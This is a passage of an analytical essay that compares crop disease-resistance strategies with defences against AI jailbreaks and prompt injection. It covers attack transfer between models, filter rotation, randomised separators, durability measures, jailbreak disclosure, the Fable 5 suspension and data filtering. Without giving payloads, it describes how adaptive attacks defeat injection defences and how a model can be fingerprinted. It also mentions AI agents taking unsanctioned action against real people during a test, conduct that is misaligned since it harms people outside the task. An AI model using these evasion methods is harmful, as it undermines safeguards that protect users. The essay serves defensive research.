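A jailbreak counted as highly reliable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. Most of the drop in correlation came from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data added little. The researchers also repeated one pretraining run with identical settings on their own computers. Tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic were enough to produce a model with noticeably different weaknesses, which had a correlation of only about 0.84 with the original model's.

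That is less encouraging for diversity than it sounds, because an attacker cares most about the prompts that work best. Chang and colleagues took the most effective tenth of prompts for each model and tried them on the others. On a model from a separate pretraining run, these prompts worked 93% as often as on the first model. When the training data also differed, they worked 92% as often. The ranking of attacks changed more. The best of 91 attack templates stayed the best on only 27% of models from another run, but this would make little difference to an attacker with a list of ten good templates.

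The models were small, with at most a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they failed to refuse many of the prompts. Part of the agreement between them comes from prompts that would break almost any such model. A frontier model resists most known jailbreaks, so two frontier models might share fewer weaknesses. Commercial systems also have external filters, which neither study tested.

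Transfer can also raise an attack's success rate. *SoK* reports that several kinds of attack succeeded more often, on average, on a second model than on the model researchers built them for. It warns that attackers may be able to develop attacks on advanced models they can access, then use those attacks on models with weaker safeguards.

If an attack on one model doesn't work on another, that may only delay an attacker who can adapt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against an AI attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Within ten rounds, Gemini and GPT-5.4 had revealed all the secrets they were supposed to protect. Claude took longer but also revealed them all. Using three different models would have forced this attacker to do the work three times. How much that helps depends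 on what each attack costs, and at a few dollars it would hardly help at all.

It is also hard to judge how varied a system's layers are from their designs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on a small open model. Without any safeguard, their main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A classifier trained to recognise harmful content reduced this to 3%. Five of the others worked in quite different ways, but none clearly changed the success rate.

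There was no evidence that any two safeguards shared weaknesses because of how they worked. Two runs of the attack with no safeguard tended to succeed on the same requests, and the overlap between pairs of safeguards was no greater than that. Most of the overlap came from some requests being easier for the attack than others. The seven safeguards combined refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with the 60% predicted from testing each one separately.

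### Rotation and stored attacks

Rotation works in crops partly because an adapted strain declines while farmers grow something else. Suppose the ability to overcome a resistance gene reduces a fungus's reproduction by 10% per generation on plants without that gene. After three seasons of ten generations each, the ratio of adapted to ordinary spores has fallen to about 4% of its original value (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). After six seasons it is below 0.2%, and the gene may be useful again for a while.

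A stored jailbreak doesn't decline while the filter it defeats is out of use. If a developer rotates three filters, using each for a month, an attacker who can defeat one of them has to wait at most two months. That may frustrate an impatient attacker, but it won't stop someone planning a serious crime over a year. Meanwhile, the attacker can work on the filter currently in use.

Developers of hosted AI systems can rotate defenses more easily than farmers can. *Virulence Adaptation by Rice Planthoppers and Leafhoppers to Resistance Genes and Loci* points out that resistance genes in rice are hard to rotate because farmers save seed and the insects migrate over long distances. Developers of hosted systems have neither problem, though old attacks still don't disappear.

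For AI, sequential release may therefore work better than rotation, which would partly reverse the breeders' ranking of strategies. A developer who can train new filters quickly would do better to retire a defeated filter permanently than to bring it back later, because attackers could reuse a stored attack against a filter that returns.

This works only if the replacement has different weaknesses. The results from Chang and colleagues suggest that repeating the same safety training in a different order barely helps, since the two versions failed on nearly the same prompts. Repeating the pretraining changed more but is far more expensive. They cite earlier work in which each pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time, or roughly $22,500 at $1.50 an hour. Pretraining a frontier model again would cost vastly more, and the best attacks would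 probably still work most of the time.

Even if a developer kept the rotation secret, an attacker who had tested each model while it was in use could probably recognise it when it returned, and so know which stored attack to use. This is because the prompts that break a model also identify it. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could match a model to another copy from the same pretraining run, out of 75 runs, 98% of the time. At 20 answers per prompt, that takes about 1,000 queries.

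### Defences that change with every request

A developer can also vary a defence at random for every request, most simply by keeping three filters and using one each time. An attacker who can defeat only one filter then has a one-in-three chance per attempt, and about an 87% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If the developer ran all three filters on every request, the same attack would never work. Random choice is therefore a poor substitute for a pyramid, unless running every filter would be too expensive or would block too many harmless requests.

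Randomness helps more if it creates a secret that the attacker has to guess. Many AI agents put a fixed separator around the text they process and tell the model to ignore any instructions in that text. An attacker who knows the separator can exploit it. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that randomly picks a different separator from a list for each request.

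If the list contains *n* separators, an attacker who knows the whole list guesses the right one with probability 1/*n*. An attack may also succeed after a wrong guess, with average probability *q*. The chance of success per attempt is

1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *q*.

With 100 separators and *q* at 5%, this is 5.95%. With 1,000 separators and *q* at 1%, it is about 1.1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts in the first case and 63 in the second.

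The formula also shows that a longer list makes guessing harder but has no effect on attacks that don't need the secret. With *q* at 5%, even an infinite list would let through one attempt in 20.

In tests with 1,200 attacks on four models, between 1.8% and 8.2% succeeded. Wang and colleagues' defence added almost no delay to each request, so it is probably worth having. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted could try to raise *q* instead of guessing the separator.

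Adaptive tests of similar defences suggest that this would work. Nasr and colleagues tested one that marks trusted text with special separators but doesn't change them for each request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. They also tested Data Sentinel, which hides a secret key in a test task and raises an alarm if outside text stops a model from repeating the key. Their attack got the system to carry out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and didn't need to discover the key.

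Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a different kind of randomness. One of their seven safeguards made four copies of each prompt, changed 10% of the characters at random, and decided the result by a vote among the model's answers to the copies. This safeguard cut the success rate of a fixed attack, which appended the same string of characters to every request, from 32% to 5%. It cut the success rate of their main attack, which searched for a fluent prompt for each request, only from 74% to 65%. Changing a few characters can stop a carefully chosen string from working but usually leaves the meaning of a sentence intact.

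In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter written in ordinary code held up better than the other defences. It checked every answer before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. This kind of filter works when the developer knows exactly what must stay secret, such as a password. Dangerous advice can be phrased in countless ways, so ordinary code can't recognise it as reliably.

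## Surveillance, replacement and the measurement of durability

An AI developer can replace a defeated filter, so a filter that lasts a month might be more useful to it than a resistance gene that lasts five years is to a wheat grower. Whether it is depends on how soon the developer notices the defeat, how quickly it can respond, and how we define durability.

### Three measures of durability

Some cases are easy to classify. One resistance in cabbage has held against a *Fusarium* fungus for more than 90 years, while the yellow rust fungus overcame the wheat gene *Yr17* in two to three seasons. For the many cases in between, van den Bosch and Gilligan (2003), in *Measures of Durability of Resistance*, used a mathematical model to compare three measures:

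- Time to invasion is the expected time from a variety's release until a virulent strain appears, by mutation or from elsewhere, and establishes a population.
- Time to takeover is the time until the virulent strain makes up 90% of the pathogen population, if a little of it was present from the start.
- Added healthy growth is the number of extra infection-free growing days that the resistant variety provides before the virulent strain takes over.

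When farmers plant more of the resistant variety, takeover gets faster because there are more plants that only the virulent strain can infect. Invasion, however, usually takes longest when the variety covers either very little of the land or nearly all of it. A newly arrived strain often dies out by chance, and it establishes with probability 1 − 1/*R*₀, where *R*₀ is the average number of new infections that each infection causes. More resistant plants raise *R*₀, which makes establishment more likely, but they also leave fewer ordinary spores that could mutate into the virulent strain.

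The total added healthy growth hardly changes with the area planted, because a larger area gives a larger benefit for a shorter time. If no spores arrive from outside, the total is proportional to ln(*V*₁/*V*₀), where *V*₀ is the amount of the virulent strain at the start and *V*₁ the amount once it has taken over. With the model's standard values, the logarithm is about 11.0. Cutting *V*₀ to a tenth raises it to 13.3, so farmers would gain only about a fifth more added growth. The model leaves out seasons, the layout of fields and fitness costs, so it is better for comparing the measures than for predicting any real variety's lifespan.

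The AI counterparts would be the time until the first jailbreak, the time until its use is widespread, and the harm prevented in the meantime. This is an analogy and not an established method, but it shows why there can be several answers to how long a safeguard lasted.

Suppose two systems would each give 100 harmful answers a month without protection. Safeguard A stops all of them for ten months. Then someone posts a jailbreak online, and the protection falls steadily to nothing over the next month. An expert breaks safeguard B after two months, but the jailbreak takes so much skill that the steady decline in protection takes 22 months.

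| Measure | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first jailbreak | 10 months | 2 months |
| Time until any attacker can use it | 11 months | 24 months |
| Harmful answers prevented | 1,050 | 1,300 |

A is better on the first measure and B on the other two. If B's system attracted only half as many harmful requests, B would prevent 650 harmful answers and A would also be better on the third measure. A developer worried about fraud, where harm builds up case by case, should care most about the third measure. The first measure matters most if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe.

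### Expert effort

Nobody publishes these three figures for AI safeguards. The closest substitute is how long an expert takes to break a safeguard. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort varied widely, though. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took about ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. The expert used an attack that was already public on the first model but needed a new one for the second. In van den Bosch and Gilligan's terms, virulence against the first model already existed, while the second still had to be invaded, so much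 of the difference may be because inventing an attack takes longer than looking one up.

AISI attributes the improvement to better safety training, extra monitoring during conversations, and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. More intelligent models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The improvement can also be narrow. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI's team took about five hours to get one model to comply with biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

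Durability in Johnson's sense depends on how long resistance lasts in wide use, which seven hours of effort does not measure. A model that takes an expert seven hours to break could be broken on the day of its release or last a year, depending on whether anyone with the skill tries. If it lasts because nobody attacks it, its resistance is as untested as that of a wheat variety grown in a region too dry for rust.

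The number of hours also depends on the attackers' tools, which keep improving. Davies, who works at AISI, calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. The 40-fold figure may understate how much the safeguards improved if the team was also better at attacking by the second test. The figure is good evidence that investment makes attacks harder, but only weak evidence about how long a safeguard will last once millions of people can use the model.

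### Rust surveys and jailbreak reports

Plant pathologists run race surveys to learn whether a resistance is failing in the field. They collect infected leaves, grow the spores on a standard set of plants that each carry a different known resistance gene, and record which plants become infected. The pattern identifies the strain's race. A survey can give other regions time to prepare. The resistance gene *Yr17*, for example, failed in the UK before it failed in Denmark, France and Germany.

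Jailbreak reports could give AI developers a similar warning, but jailbreaks are harder to survey than rust because they can evade every monitor, while anyone walking through a field can see rust pustules. Publishing a working jailbreak also helps attackers, whereas publishing a survey can't help the rust fungus, so AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than plant pathologists do.

Developers pay outsiders to report jailbreaks privately through bug bounty programmes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that these programmes keep too much secret. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete reporting routes. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require a confidentiality agreement that bars researchers from disclosing their findings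 without permission.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others. The equivalent in crops would be British pathologists needing a seed company's permission to tell Germany about *Yr17*. Some companies may have no effective way to receive such reports at all. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

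Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and publish how long each company takes to fix them. A similar body, CERT/CC, has coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it has an interest in better reporting, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The published fix times would also be the best available data on how long safeguards stay broken.

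A clearing house would need a common way to grade reports. Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the last. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it.

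A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when in this example no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a rust strain's virulence to a resistance gene matters little if no farmer grows crops with that gene.

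### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The draft scale came out of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small number of trusted organisations. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

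The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls their method a narrow jailbreak that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company objected that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It added that testers, including AISI and the US government, had spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

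Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that blocking them would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

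Fable 5's safeguards lasted three days at most when measured by time to first jailbreak, but the jailbreak did almost no harm if Anthropic's tests are right, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its model back on sale. The government's worry was also reasonable, because an attacker who plans ahead can use a narrow jailbreak as a first step towards a broader one. But that argument applies to almost every model, and it would justify a recall only if the narrow jailbreak made a broader one easier to find.

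Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on June 30. However, the classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding. The company opened a public programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise the programme because it requires no confidentiality agreement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from the US commerce secretary reportedly says that Anthropic also agreed to notify the government of malicious activity.

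### Speed of replacement

The Fable 5 restrictions lasted 18 days, including the negotiations and the training of a new classifier, whereas a new British winter cereal takes nine years or more to develop.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few. The best method retrained an input filter. After one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of known types of attack more than 240-fold and that of new variations about 15-fold.

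If an attack had worked on 48% of attempts, those reductions would leave 0.2% for the known type and 3.2% for a new variation. A 3.2% success rate is still a problem when attackers can retry. The patch also can't help until the developer has seen an example of the attack, so fast patching depends on surveillance to find one.

The faster a developer notices and fixes jailbreaks, the smaller the share of time in which a working one exists. If attackers need *F* days to find a new jailbreak after each fix, and the developer needs *R* days to notice and fix it, that share is *R*/(*F* + *R*).

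| Days to find a jailbreak | Days to notice and fix it | Share of time with a working jailbreak | New jailbreaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 9.1 |
| 30 | 5 | 14% | 10.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 14% | 5.2 |

Fixing jailbreaks twice as fast reduces the time a system is exposed by exactly as much as making them twice as hard to find. If harm accumulates with time, a developer can choose whichever is cheaper. But faster fixes slightly increase the number of jailbreaks per year, because attackers start on the next one sooner. If each jailbreak carries a similar risk of catastrophe no matter how briefly it works, making jailbreaks harder to find is clearly better.

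The same formula shows why breeders have to develop new resistance while the old resistance still works. If a gene lasts five years and its replacement takes nine, starting only after the gene fails would leave farmers unprotected 64% of the time. CIMMYT had virtually stopped developing new resistance to stem rust when Ug99 arrived.

AI developers can repair a hosted system after it fails, but each new filter can block more harmless requests, as Anthropic's did. A developer who patches every minor jailbreak could gradually make the model useless for legitimate work. A severity scale helps developers identify which jailbreaks are too minor to justify blocking more harmless requests.

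### Models that developers can't recall

None of this works for a model with published weights. Anyone can keep a copy, cheaply remove its refusal training and run it without filters, and the developer can't patch that copy. The attacker also wants to keep a copy that has lost its safeguards, whereas a farmer at least wants to replace a variety that has lost its resistance.

The remaining option is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Early results looked promising. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained without material on dangerous biology resisted further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text).

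In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from AISI and elsewhere, reported a less encouraging result for specialised biological models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to learn patterns in proteins by predicting hidden parts of their sequences. Some models were trained on the full dataset and others on the same data without viral proteins.

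As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the shortfall on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses.

Filtering was also cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, the models regained the lost performance. The most expensive case, recovering the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences, took 12–20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47–79. By a standard rule of thumb for estimating training compute, this retraining used less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model originally. It made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, which resembles a fitness cost, but at one model size where the researchers measured this, the loss was less than a tenth of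 the gain.

These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of ten thousand training steps on the filtered language model would cost about $50. Filtering was still much harder to undo than refusal training. The main obstacles are getting the right data and knowing how to use it, which may stop a novice but not a well-equipped group. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly describes data filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them outright.

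Open models also limit how much a hosted model's safeguards can achieve. AISI put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. If an open model can give the same dangerous help eight months after a hosted one, the hosted model's safeguards prevent little of that harm afterwards, even if nobody breaks them. AISI argues that this delay, which it calls an "adaptation buffer", is still valuable because society can use it to prepare. Eight months would be a short time for a wheat gene's resistance to last, but it might be long enough to fix a class of software flaws that a new model can find.

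### Integrated disease management

In integrated disease management, farmers combine resistance with other measures. They destroy stray plants that carry the rust fungus between seasons, sow varieties that ripen before rust peaks, and spray fungicide when the crop most needs it. North American governments also spent decades removing barberry, the shrub on which the stem rust fungus reproduces sexually. This gave the fungus fewer chances to combine virulence genes.

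Several weak measures together can stop an epidemic. Suppose a rust pustule would normally produce eight new ones. If resistance stops 60% of infections, fungicide stops half of the rest, and early ripening prevents 40% of those that remain, each pustule produces 8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.96 new ones, and the disease slowly dies out. With fewer spores, the resistance gene should also stay effective longer.

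AI developers have rough counterparts. Access checks control who can use a dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations. Account bans remove known attackers, as hygiene removes sources of infection. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate jailbreaks that its filters missed.

Other controls are outside the AI system. A company that makes DNA to order can screen both customers and sequences, and a software firm can fix a flaw before anyone uses a jailbroken model to exploit it. These controls may hold up better than another filter would against an attacker who plans ahead, because the attacker can build a copy of a filter and practise on it, but can't easily do the same with a DNA company's staff and customer checks. These outside controls also still work when the dangerous advice comes from an open model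 or a textbook.

But the multiplication is less reliable than in a field. A fungus has to get past every measure in every generation, whereas a person who has passed an identity check, or stolen the account of someone who has, can keep using that access. Access checks also burden legitimate users. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are meant to block much of professional security testers' everyday work, because the company can't yet reliably tell who they are.

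### Deterrence

A rust spore can't be deterred, because it infects the plant it lands on if it is able to, however many spores failed before it. People can decide that an attack isn't worth the risk, so a developer may be able to deter some of them without blocking anything.

Suppose a fraudster values a successful jailbreak at $10,000 and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, so an attempt is worth $500 on average. If an attempt costs $20 and carries a 2% chance of a $50,000 penalty, its expected cost is $1,020, and a sensible fraudster won't try even though the filter would let one attempt in 20 through.

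The example also shows that deterrence is fragile. If the fraudster uses a resold account from a country that doesn't prosecute, the chance of a penalty might fall to 0.2%. The expected cost is then $120, and attacking is worthwhile again. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer leaves the developer no record to investigate.

The most dangerous attackers may also be the hardest to deter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and that some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attackers can't be deterred, and that the threat of punishment stops 90% of the others. The number of attackers falls by 89%, to 109, but if most of the potential harm comes from the ten who can't be deterred, the risk falls far less.

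Some attacks have no human attacker to deter. AISI disclosed an incident in 2026 in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. Liability might make the people who run such tests more careful, but nobody knows whether threatening the agents with punishment would have any useful effect.

Deterrence can damage surveillance. Testing a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that legal protections for researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. An honest researcher with a career to lose may be easier to deter than a criminal, and when that happens the developer loses a report that would have led to a fix. Developers could avoid much of this problem by promising not to ban or sue people who report jailbreaks responsibly.

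Attackers who fear detection or cost are probably easier to stop than a pathogen when they want money and need a hosted model, as in much ordinary crime. Against a group that accepts any risk or has a good enough open model, developers and governments have to rely on controls that work whether or not the attacker is afraid.
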